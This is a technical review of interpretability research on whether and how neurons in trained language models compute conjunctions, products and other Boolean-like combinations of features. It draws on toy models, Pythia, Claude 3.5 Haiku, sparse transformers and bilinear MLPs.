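Another series of experiments replaced the ANDs with a simpler function of one feature at a time. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features between −1 and 1. A residual connection carried x past the neurons, so they only had to compute the 100 ReLUs. The trained network had a lower loss than the obvious solution of computing 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest, apparently because the ReLUs for different features shared neurons.

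Braun and colleagues used a toy model to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. They called what the model had learned "compressed computation" because they suspected that, unlike computation in superposition, it might not depend much on the inputs being sparse.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network stored its 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, where two directions typically overlap by about 0.03. The connection therefore passed on each x with a little of the other features mixed in, and the neurons could lower the loss by correcting this. The neurons' target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the unwanted mixing.

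The obvious solution, ignoring half the features, gives an average loss of 0.083 per feature. With M set to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs did no better. With a random M, the loss fell as the scale of the mixing increased to about 0.03, then rose again. When Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. This is strong evidence that the original result depended on the linear term Mx. However, a solution they built by hand from M didn't reach the trained network's loss, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

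Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the residual connection and replaced mean squared error with the mean fourth power of the error. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on half its features and none on the rest, or an error of 0.75 on all of them. The mean squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, so minimising it favours ignoring half the features. The mean fourth power is 0.5 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so minimising it favours computing all the features imperfectly.

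Accordingly, their networks trained with squared error learned half the features and ignored the others. Those trained with the fourth power of the error learned all 100 about equally well, with a loss about 1/28 that of the obvious solution. Every exponent tested above 2, starting at 2.5, had a similar effect.

In the fourth-power network, each feature has a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 on its codeword and slightly negative elsewhere. When the feature is positive, its codeword neurons activate, and the readout identifies the feature from that pattern. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto the codeword of another, and the strongest output was always the second feature's. A network built from the codewords and three numbers had a loss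 only 13% higher than the trained network's.

The outputs are systematically too small. An active feature interferes with the outputs of other features that share its neurons, and shrinking every output limits this interference. The sparse codewords resemble Hänni and colleagues' random connections, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match only suggestive, because their network computes ReLUs of continuous values instead of ANDs.

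Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks. For 100 features and 50 neurons, any linear readout has a mean squared interference of at least 0.01, or a root mean square of about 0.1 per pair of features. In networks trained on the fourth power of the error, the best readout's interference was within 0.02% of the minimum for their size, but with squared error it was 19 to 32 times the minimum. Random directions also come within 0.05% of the minimum, so low interference alone doesn't show that a network has learned an efficient arrangement. Language models minimise cross-entropy instead, so these experiments don't establish which solution they would favour.

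### ANDs in random networks

Hänni and colleagues prove that an untrained ReLU layer, with random weights and no biases, makes the AND of every pair of features readable if few features are present at once and the layer has about 1/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The readout for a pair of features adds the activations of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. In the simplest case, every weight is 1 or −1 and the four sign combinations are equally common.

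| Weights on the pair | Neither present | First only | Second only | Both | Sign in readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | + |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | − |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | − |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | |

Half the total equals the AND. Newgas's network learned the same combination, A + C − B1 − B2. Other features that are present add noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the layer gets wider.

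Hänni and colleagues build this readout from known weights, so their construction doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on limited data would find it. But when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout learned a similar pattern. Training the first layer as well reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

So even a probe that returns 0, 0, 0 and 1 for "Eiffel AND Tower" doesn't show that the model uses the conjunction, or that training contributed to it. The same applies to other Boolean functions. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why probes can find the XOR of seemingly arbitrary features in language models. In Newgas's circuit, a probe can read XOR as (20/3) · (B1 + B2 − 2C), though this takes larger readout weights than reading a single feature.

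Running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the probe's success doesn't depend on the model's training. Testing whether the model uses the conjunction would require removing the direction the probe reads and checking whether predictions about the Eiffel Tower get worse while those about other towers don't.

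## Do neurons in trained language models compute conjunctions?

"Social security" means something that neither word means alone. Pythia reads it as two tokens, so the model has to combine them somewhere. A probe can read the AND of two features even from a random layer, so finding the combination with a probe doesn't show that neurons compute it. Better evidence comes from how individual neurons respond, and from how the model's predictions change when researchers alter those neurons.

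### Neurons for pairs of words

Gurnee and colleagues started from the thousand most common two-word sequences in held-out text from the Pile. They removed pairs in which one word often predicts the other, and kept 21 that mean something quite different from their parts, such as "prime factors", "living room" and "social security". For each pair, they collected up to 2,000 short passages ending in the pair, 4,000 ending in the first word and a different second word, and 4,000 ending in the second word after a different first word. They then looked for neurons whose activation at the last token separated passages ending in the pair from the others.

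For every pair, many neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a larger sample of text they also responded to many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant". Sixteen of its 20 strongest activations over 10 billion tokens were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who interpreted the neuron from those 20 examples would miss both English phrases.

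Combining a few neurons removes most of the ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues added up three neurons from one layer that all respond to "social security". The sum separated this phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed, although some other phrases activated the individual neurons more strongly. An example with made-up activations shows how this can happen:

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
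|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "prime factors" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "living room" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "social media" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Social security" is the only phrase in the table that activates all three neurons, so a later neuron that reads the sum of their activations with a threshold of 2.5 responds only to that phrase. Going by neuron 1 alone, we would pick "prime factors" instead.

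These results show that Pythia's neurons detect word pairs, but not that each neuron's own GELU computes the AND. The non-linear excess depends on a neuron's response when neither word is present, which was not measured because every passage contains at least one of the two. A linear unit with a suitable cut-off would also pass the test. A neuron in layer 3 could pass by copying an AND that layer 1 had already computed.

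Gurnee and colleagues call the classification task "easy". It only requires distinguishing a word pair from phrases that share one of its words, not from all other phrases. The surrounding text may also help. For example, passages ending in "social security" probably mention pensions more often than those ending in "social media".

They raise this point when comparing neurons with random mixtures of neurons. The 50 best neurons in a layer detected the pairs better than the 50 best mixtures, and they suspect that a harder task would widen the gap. This is indirect evidence that the GELU matters, since nothing else in the layer distinguishes individual neurons from mixtures.

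### Two hypotheses about athletes' names

Google DeepMind's team ran a much more detailed test on Pythia 2.8B, using about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each name has two tokens. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the surname's position, and MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the two name parts into a representation of the sport. The team isolated these five layers as a smaller model, which gets the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

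The input to this smaller model is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, so the input's non-linear excess is zero. Any excess in the output must therefore arise within the five layers. The team wanted to know what each neuron contributes to that excess.

They tested both of their hypotheses about how names share neurons. In "single-step detokenization", each neuron works directly from the name parts and writes facts about the athletes it detects. In "hash and lookup", early layers give every full name its own direction, famous or not, and later layers connect the known ones to their sports. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions:

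| Question | Each neuron does its own AND | Hash, then look up |
|---|---|---|
| Do later MLP layers depend on earlier ones? | No | Yes |
| Do the same neurons supply every fact about an athlete? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| When can a probe read the sport? | Gradually, as each layer adds to it | Suddenly, once lookup begins |
| Do early layers respond differently to known and made-up names? | Yes | No |

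The team chose deliberately strict versions of both, expecting neither to be exactly right.

### Why the simple AND account failed

To test whether the MLP layers depend on each other, the team cut the connections between them one pair at a time. They replaced what the earlier layer passes to the later one with its average, but didn't change what the earlier layer passes to the attention heads. The predictions got clearly worse, especially when they cut connections from layer 2.

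This result could have another explanation. If layer 2 always doubled the surname vector, later neurons would come to rely on the doubled version, and cutting the connection would disrupt them even though layer 2 had not combined the names.

The next test concerned nine facts that the model knows about Michael Jordan. The team replaced each of the 51,200 neurons in the five layers with its average, one at a time, at the " Jordan" token. A neuron's effect on one fact hardly predicted its effect on another, whereas a neuron that detects the name and writes everything the model knows about him should have mattered for all nine. The only moderate correlation was between effects on the year of his NBA draft, 1984, and effects on the year of an Olympics he played in, 1992, perhaps because both answers are years.

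This test covers only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is missing. It also doesn't rule out neurons that detect "Michael Jordan" but write only some of the facts about him.

The most direct test compares each neuron's non-linear excess before and after its GELU. These three toy neurons, with ReLU in place of GELU, show why both measurements are necessary:

| Neuron | Stage | Neither | First name only | Surname only | Both | Excess |
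|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes an AND | Before | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | After | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies an AND | Before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | After | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always silent | Before | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| | After | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron that computes an AND and the one that copies it have the same outputs, but of the two, the ReLU increases the excess only for the neuron that computes the AND. The ReLU also increases the silent neuron's excess by 1, although that neuron never activates. The team found many such neurons and avoided counting them by treating a negative excess before the GELU as zero.

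For each athlete, they multiplied every neuron's gain by its direct effect on an attention head in layer 16 that extracts the sport, then added up the results. This sum made up a median of 23% of the total excess that reaches the sport prediction through the same head.

For a typical athlete, less than a quarter of the conjunction came from neurons that computed an AND and sent it directly to the head. The conjunction was not present in the name parts to begin with, so the rest also arose in these layers, but it reached the head indirectly, through neurons that passed on or reworked what neurons in earlier layers had computed.

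The team warns against relying too heavily on this measure because it is complicated and involved many subjective choices, though they found the result robust to those choices. The measure also treats negative excess as zero, which could hide ANDs that use GELU's dip below zero. When the team tried to include these, the share was still far below 100%.

### The baseball neuron

One neuron in layer 5 activates more strongly for baseball players than for other athletes. If you pick one baseball player and one other athlete at random, the neuron activates more strongly for the baseball player 89.3% of the time (this is its ROC AUC). Replacing the neuron's activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which is equivalent to the typical probability of the right answer falling from about 85% to 75%.

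This is a real neuron that responds to many different players and writes the same answer for all of them. It is closer to an OR over names and doesn't compute the AND of one first name and one surname.

Part of the neuron's input is baseball information that earlier layers have begun to write. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it strengthens this signal. Removing the signal's direction and two other baseball-related directions from the input weights lowered the ROC AUC only from 88.7% to 83%, so the neuron also detects baseball players in some other way.

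If that other way is a lookup, it should depend on information specific to each athlete. To check, the team removed from each athlete's vector the part in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still reached about 60%, where chance is 50%. They later decided this result was ambiguous, because a "baseball" direction shared by all the baseball players could partly survive the removal if each player's vector is noisy enough.

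The neuron probably has other uses outside this dataset. It was active in baseball-like contexts in news articles, but on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to " goal" in "goalkeeping".

### How much hashing is there?

The strict version of hash and lookup failed too. Even on the plain sum of the name parts, a probe predicted the sport of athletes outside its training set with about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance, probably because some athletes have a distinctive name token that is enough to suggest a sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly across layers instead of staying flat until lookup began. It rose more at layer 5, only partly because of the baseball neuron. MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for made-up ones, so the early layers treat familiar names differently.

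The layers do combine names much as a hash would, however. To measure this, the team computed the non-linear excess of a layer's whole output vector f, with Tim Duncan as the "neither" case:

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) − f(Michael Duncan) − f(Tim Jordan)

They divided its length by the length they got when they replaced Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan with unrelated made-up names. The ratio is 0 if the layer is linear in the name parts, and 1 if swapping the surnames produces names as different from the originals as unrelated names are.

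For most MLP layers, the ratio was between 0.6 and 0.7. Randomly shuffling the weights lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.4, so the trained layers combine names more than an arbitrary non-linear layer would. In the residual stream, which still contains the original sum, the ratio rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. Using pairs of made-up names made no significant difference, which suggests that the layers combine first names and surnames in general, not just the names of people the model learned about in training.

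A model may not use all the conjunctions that its MLP layers compute. The team suggests that if "mathematical text" and "the word 'the'" are both features, an MLP layer will naturally represent their intersection, even if no later layer uses it. This could explain why researchers find features such as "the word 'the' in mathematical texts".

### A lookup built by hand

A small network built by hand shows what the extra layer achieves. With two hidden neurons in an earlier layer, the last neuron can respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without the false matches that a single neuron can't avoid:

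- h₁ = ReLU(Michael − Tim + Jordan − Duncan)
- h₂ = ReLU(−Michael + Tim − Jordan + Duncan)
- basketball = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

| Name | h₁ | h₂ | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The factual knowledge is in the last neuron, which adds up the hashed names of basketball players. The hidden neurons only separate the names, and random weights can do some of this separation.

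Suppose each hidden neuron has a random weight of 1 or −1 on every name part, and no bias. It then responds to a name only if both parts have a weight of 1. When each name is represented as the sum of its parts, two names that share a first name have a cosine similarity of 0.5. After a wide random layer, the correlation between their activations is only 1/3. For names with no part in common, both figures are zero. A later neuron that adds up a list of names therefore gets less false input from people who share only a first or last name with someone on the list.

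Hashing also uses neurons that are not specific to any fact. Storing one of three sports for 1,500 athletes takes at least about 2,400 bits (1,500 · log₂ 3), while the five MLP layers contain about 262 million weights, so these sports alone would put almost no pressure on the model to share neurons. Any such pressure must come from what else these layers store, which makes the layers hard to understand from the athletes alone.

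### Features for pairs of digits

Finding the last digit of a sum is another task where knowing only one input doesn't help. If one number ends in 6, the sum can still end in any digit from 0 to 9, depending on the other number. A table covering every pair of last digits needs 100 entries, ten for each possible answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a range of tasks, including addition. A review of the paper describes a feature that activates when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. This is an AND of two digits. A feature for "the answer ends in 5" would be an OR of ten such ANDs.

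But the feature belongs to a replacement model, a separate set of 30 million units that Anthropic trained to imitate Claude's MLP layers, so it isn't one of Claude's own neurons. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). Its non-linearity, JumpReLU, outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. With a threshold of 1.5, a unit that receives 1 from each of two digits outputs 0 if only one is present and 2 if both are.

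The replacement model therefore computes a clean AND in a single step, but the real neurons may need several layers to produce the same effect, as they do for athletes' names. Training also penalises the replacement model for having many active units, which favours one unit per common combination even if Claude spreads the computation over many neurons.

Lindsey and colleagues treat the resulting diagrams as hypotheses about Claude, which they test by suppressing or adding features in the original model. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Suppressing or adding a feature can show that the model's answer depends on it, but not which neurons computed it.

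Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add two numbers by rotating along it, as on a clock. On a clock face with ten hours, each hour covers 36 degrees, so 6 lies at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

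The trigonometric formula for the result, cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, uses products of the two numbers' coordinates instead of a table of ANDs. The two accounts concern different models, so both could be right.

Repeating the analysis on real neurons, by measuring their non-linear excess across all 100 pairs of last digits, would help to settle how the models combine digits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, which suggests that fitted replacements for neurons aren't always necessary.

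### A circuit for closing quotation marks

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues avoid this difficulty, because their circuits consist of the model's own neurons. One of these circuits decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes four steps:

1. The model represents an opening single quote in one channel (coordinate) of the residual stream and an opening double quote in another.
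2. The first MLP layer converts these into a channel that detects any quote and a channel that distinguishes the two kinds.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the "any quote" channel to find the opening quote, and copies its type to the last token.
4. The model predicts the matching quote.

Two neurons carry out the second step: a single-quote neuron with activation s and a double-quote neuron with activation d. If we scale both activations to 1 when the neurons are active, the two output channels are s + d and d − s.

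| Opening quote | s | d | Any quote (s + d) | Type (d − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Double | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "any quote" channel is an OR and the "type" channel is a difference. Both arise when the neurons' outputs add up in the residual stream, so neither neuron computes them alone. (Gao and colleagues' text calls these channels neurons, but their diagram shows them as part of the residual stream.)

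This computation doesn't need an AND or, in principle, any non-linearity. An opening token can't contain both kinds of quote, so the OR never has to cap a sum of 2, and a linear map could compute both channels. The GELUs may instead keep the two detectors inactive at other tokens. The attention head comes closer to an AND, because it passes on the quote type only from positions where it detects a quote.

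The evidence that the model uses this circuit is strong. The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside the circuit at average values, and it failed when they removed the circuit. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that the two neurons and the head's channels have to the rest of the network.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with learned maps between their activations. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote, changed the sparse model's "type" channel to its value for a single quote, and used the maps to transfer the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of predicting a single quote rose steeply. The ordinary model therefore seems to represent the quote type too, though the experiment doesn't show which of its neurons compute it.

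Logic gates have inputs that are either on or off, but this is only partly true of features, even in sparse models. When Gao and colleagues restricted every value in a circuit to two levels, the model could often still do the task, but the results varied a lot. Some features have more than two meaningful levels. For example, one in the bracket-depth circuit takes different values for no list, a list and a nested list.

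### What single weights show about the gates

Removing the weight on x from an AND gate, ReLU(x + y − 1), changes the output only when both features are present. Removing it from ReLU(x + y), which acts as an OR when x and y never occur together, changes the output whenever x is present. So the inputs on which removing a weight changes a neuron's output give some indication of what the neuron computes.

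Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, collected this kind of information automatically. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A good rule had to pass two checks:

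- Restoring the weight only where the rule holds should recover most of its effect on the model's loss.
- Restoring it everywhere else should recover very little.

They scored each rule by its worse result on these checks, where 1 is perfect, and rejected rules that scored below 0.75 or applied to more than half of all tokens.

On the strictest measure, which repeats the test on ten new samples of text, 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable rule. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, trained on simple stories, 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same architecture, and 0.4% for the 70M Pythia model. On a simpler measure, the rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

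Most of the rules concern a single token, and a smaller number also check a neighbouring one. The neurons that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined in detail look more like ORs and differences than ANDs. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. It has nine non-zero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. A token can belong to only one of these groups, so adding the groups' contributions gives an OR.

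Similarly, the double-quote neuron's four input weights matter in different settings, including assigned strings, dictionary entries and the documentation strings of Python functions.

A neuron in the simple-stories model computes something closer to a difference than to a conjunction. It subtracts evidence against a speech verb from evidence for one, then applies a threshold to the result. Its positive weights respond to verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered", and its negative weights respond to verbs of thought such as "believed", to "would" and "could", and to punctuation. Its average pre-activation is −2.0, where GELU is close to zero, and its highest values are between 3.5 and 3.9. The negative weights may be necessary because the representations of speech verbs and thought verbs overlap.

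One weight in the quote-closing circuit depends on a combination of tokens. It makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while a string is still open. Rules based only on the current token failed, with a best score of −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Rules that could also use up to eight earlier tokens reached a score of 0.83.

An AND gate would produce this pattern, but so would a neuron that reads a combination already computed in an earlier layer, or one whose output later layers use only inside strings. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their method can show when a weight matters but not what it computes. Measuring the neuron's non-linear excess before and after its GELU would help distinguish these cases, since the excess should increase across the GELU only if the neuron computes the AND itself.

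## When does a neuron multiply its inputs instead of switching on and off?

A neuron such as ReLU(x + y − 1) is on when x + y exceeds 1 and off otherwise. GELU and SiLU curve smoothly near zero, and in that range a few neurons together can multiply x by y. In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies two values computed from the input.

### How GELU can multiply two numbers

In the formula GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), Φ is 1/2 at z = 0 and rises there at a rate of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For small z, therefore,

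GELU(z) ≈ z/2 + z²/√(2π)

The squared term makes multiplication possible, because (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy. If we subtract GELU(x) and GELU(y) from GELU(x + y), only the 2xy part remains, which leaves 2xy/√(2π) = √(2/π) · xy. Multiplying by √(π/2), about 1.25, gives

√(π/2) · [GELU(x + y) − GELU(x) − GELU(y)] ≈ xy

For x = y = 0.2, the bracket is 0.26217 − 2 · 0.11585 = 0.03047, and the result is 0.038. The true product is 0.04.

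| x | y | xy | GELU formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 | −0.040 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |

The bracket is also the non-linear excess of a GELU neuron with no bias, since GELU(0) = 0. SiLU works the same way, with a factor of 2 in place of √(π/2). With ReLU, the bracket is exactly zero for any two positive inputs.

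*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) uses this identity to prove that a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent, which requires multiplication, on examples in its prompt. One line of the proof doubles the squared term by mistake, but the final formula is right. To handle larger numbers, the proof divides the inputs by a constant N and multiplies the result by N². For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 5.6 with N = 10 and 5.996 with N = 100. But multiplying by N² also magnifies errors. If one activation is off by 0.001, the answer is off by about 0.13 with N = 10 and by about 12.5 with N = 100.

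Akyürek and colleagues also need neurons that pass a number on unchanged, so they add a large bias N and subtract it afterwards. This works because GELU(N + x) − N is almost exactly x when N is large. Depending on its weights and bias, a GELU neuron can help multiply inputs, act as a switch, or pass its input on unchanged. But they chose these weights by hand, so their proof that a transformer could work this way doesn't show that training produces such neurons.

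A neuron's resting pre-activation, b, affects how well it can multiply. For small x and y, the excess is about φ(b) · (2 − b²) · xy, where φ is the height of the bell curve. The coefficient of xy is 0.80 at b = 0 and falls to zero at b = −1.41. It is only 0.08 at b = −1.25, the value Tuomi found for the median neuron in layer 10 of Phi-2. Most neurons in that layer would therefore multiply poorly on a typical token, although some tokens bring their pre-activations closer to zero.

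### A product as an AND without a threshold

When x and y are 0 or 1, their product is their AND. For other values, it differs from the ReLU gate:

| x | y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

One very strong feature can activate the ReLU gate by itself, whereas the product is zero if either feature is absent. The product also gives some output when both features are half present. But it lets small amounts of noise through. If x is 1 and interference raises y from 0 to 0.1, the product is 0.1, while the gate ReLU(2(x + y) − 3) still outputs zero. The product also responds to two negative inputs as strongly as to two positive ones.

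### Four sign combinations in a gated neuron

A SwiGLU neuron outputs SiLU(g) · u, where g is the gate's weighted sum and u is the linear value. If g is 1 when "Eiffel" is present and 0 otherwise, and u does the same for "Tower", the neuron outputs 0.73 when both are present and exactly 0 when either is missing, with no bias needed.

Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, present a tool for inspecting such neurons. They argue that looking at positive activations is not enough, because g and u can each be positive or negative and the four combinations sometimes do quite different things. The size of the inputs matters as well:

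| Gate g | Value u | Both of size 0.2 | Both of size 2 | Both of size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.022 | 3.52 | 63.98 |
| Positive | Negative | −0.022 | −3.52 | −63.98 |
| Negative | Positive | −0.018 | −0.48 | −0.02 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.018 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

When the gate input g and the value u are both small, the neuron behaves much like a plain multiplier, so two negative inputs give a positive activation. When both are large, a negative g brings the activation close to zero. For example, the activation is about 64 when g and u are both 8, but only about 0.02 when they are both −8. A moderately negative g weakens the signal without removing it, and the activation can still be large because SiLU(g) can fall to about −0.28 and u has no limit. With g = −1.28 and u = −20, the activation is 5.6, although neither of the neuron's two directions is present in the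 input.

When the gate is positive and the value is negative, the neuron writes the reverse of its output vector at full strength, which has no counterpart in the ReLU gate. In their earlier study of OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 30 whose gate opens when the model is not yet predicting "when". If the context suggests a time expression, the value is negative and the neuron promotes "when". Otherwise, the value is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. Someone who looked only at the positive activations would conclude that the neuron's function is to suppress the word.

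Its largest negative activations are often on "at" where the text should read "at once". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the training data contained machine-made paraphrases with "at when" instead, and they found one such text online.

A neuron in layer 28 is closer to the ordinary AND. It promotes "well" when gate and value both indicate that "well" is a likely next word, which is the "double checking" described earlier. Its strongest activation in the sample is on "Oh", just before ", well". If gate and value read the same direction, both would be positive on half of all possible inputs. If they read directions at right angles, both are positive on only a quarter. The activation is also positive on the quarter where both are negative, but the SiLU keeps it small.

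Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons from the last layers because they expected them to be interpretable, so we can't infer from these examples how common this behaviour is.

The sign of u is partly a convention, because flipping the signs of both a neuron's value weights and its output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. The sign of g matters because SiLU responds differently to positive and negative gate values.

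Sign combinations also let one neuron pick out both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without responding positively to the mixed-up names, which a single ReLU neuron can't do. Let the gate read Michael − Tim and the value read Jordan − Duncan:

| Name | g | u | g · u | SiLU(g) · u | ReLU(g) · u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
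| Tim Jordan | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.73 | −1 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain product gives the right output for both players and writes the opposite of "basketball" for the mixed-up names. The SiLU weakens the signal for Tim Duncan, and a ReLU gate removes it. Dividing the gate's weights by 10 would make SiLU's responses to the two players nearly equal (0.052 and 0.048), but would leave a much smaller activation for the output weights to amplify. Multiplying them by 8 instead would make the neuron act as a switch again.

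### What happens without the curve

The shape of the gate may matter little to a model's performance. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports that models trained with a gate that falls back towards zero for large inputs reach losses similar to those of SwiGLU models, although the two kinds of model use their MLPs differently. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) removed the gate's activation function, so each neuron in a bilinear MLP simply multiplies two weighted sums of its input.

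They compared the options in a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories:

| Gate | Loss after the same number of epochs | Loss after the same training time |
|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReLU | 1.332 | 1.337 |
| SiLU | 1.321 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. Bilinear layers were faster to compute, so both models took about the same time to reach that loss, though Pearce and colleagues note that better-optimised code could change this.

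They also made the gate linear in an already trained model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. SiLU is the function z · sigmoid(βz) with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always 1/2, so the gate is linear. They lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of extra training, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that received the same extra training but kept its SiLU. The linear version's perplexity was about 5% higher, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended.

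This shows that products can replace most of what the curve contributes. The original TinyLlama may still have used the curve, since its weights had time to adapt during the extra training.

The main attraction of bilinear layers is that we can read their computation from the weights. For any direction in the output, the layer computes a sum of squares:

output = λ₁ · (v₁ · x)² + λ₂ · (v₂ · x)² + …

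The vectors v are at right angles to each other (they are the eigenvectors of a matrix that lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts), and each λ is a positive or negative number, the eigenvalue. An AND has a recognisable form in this notation:

xy = ½ · ((x + y)/√2)² − ½ · ((x − y)/√2)²

The product xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², a quadratic form with one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. If only x is present, the two terms are equal and cancel. If x and y are both present and equally strong, x − y is zero and only the positive term remains.

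Pearce and colleagues found nearly this pattern in the fourth layer of their story model, using sparse autoencoders to obtain input and output features. One output feature, which they call "not good", activates on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes words such as "good" and "safe" as the next token. It has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Features for negation and features that promote negative words such as "bad" interact strongly with each other and hardly at all with themselves, so the output needs both. In a gloomy passage, for example, the model predicts a negative word, and "not" reverses the prediction ("it was not safe").

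The two eigenvectors' estimate of the feature's activation has a correlation of only 0.66 with the real activation, and Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. But in three bilinear language models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most output features, measured only on inputs where the feature was active.

That figure depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one test on a model with 335 million parameters, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed. Some of the apparent simplicity may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the layer.

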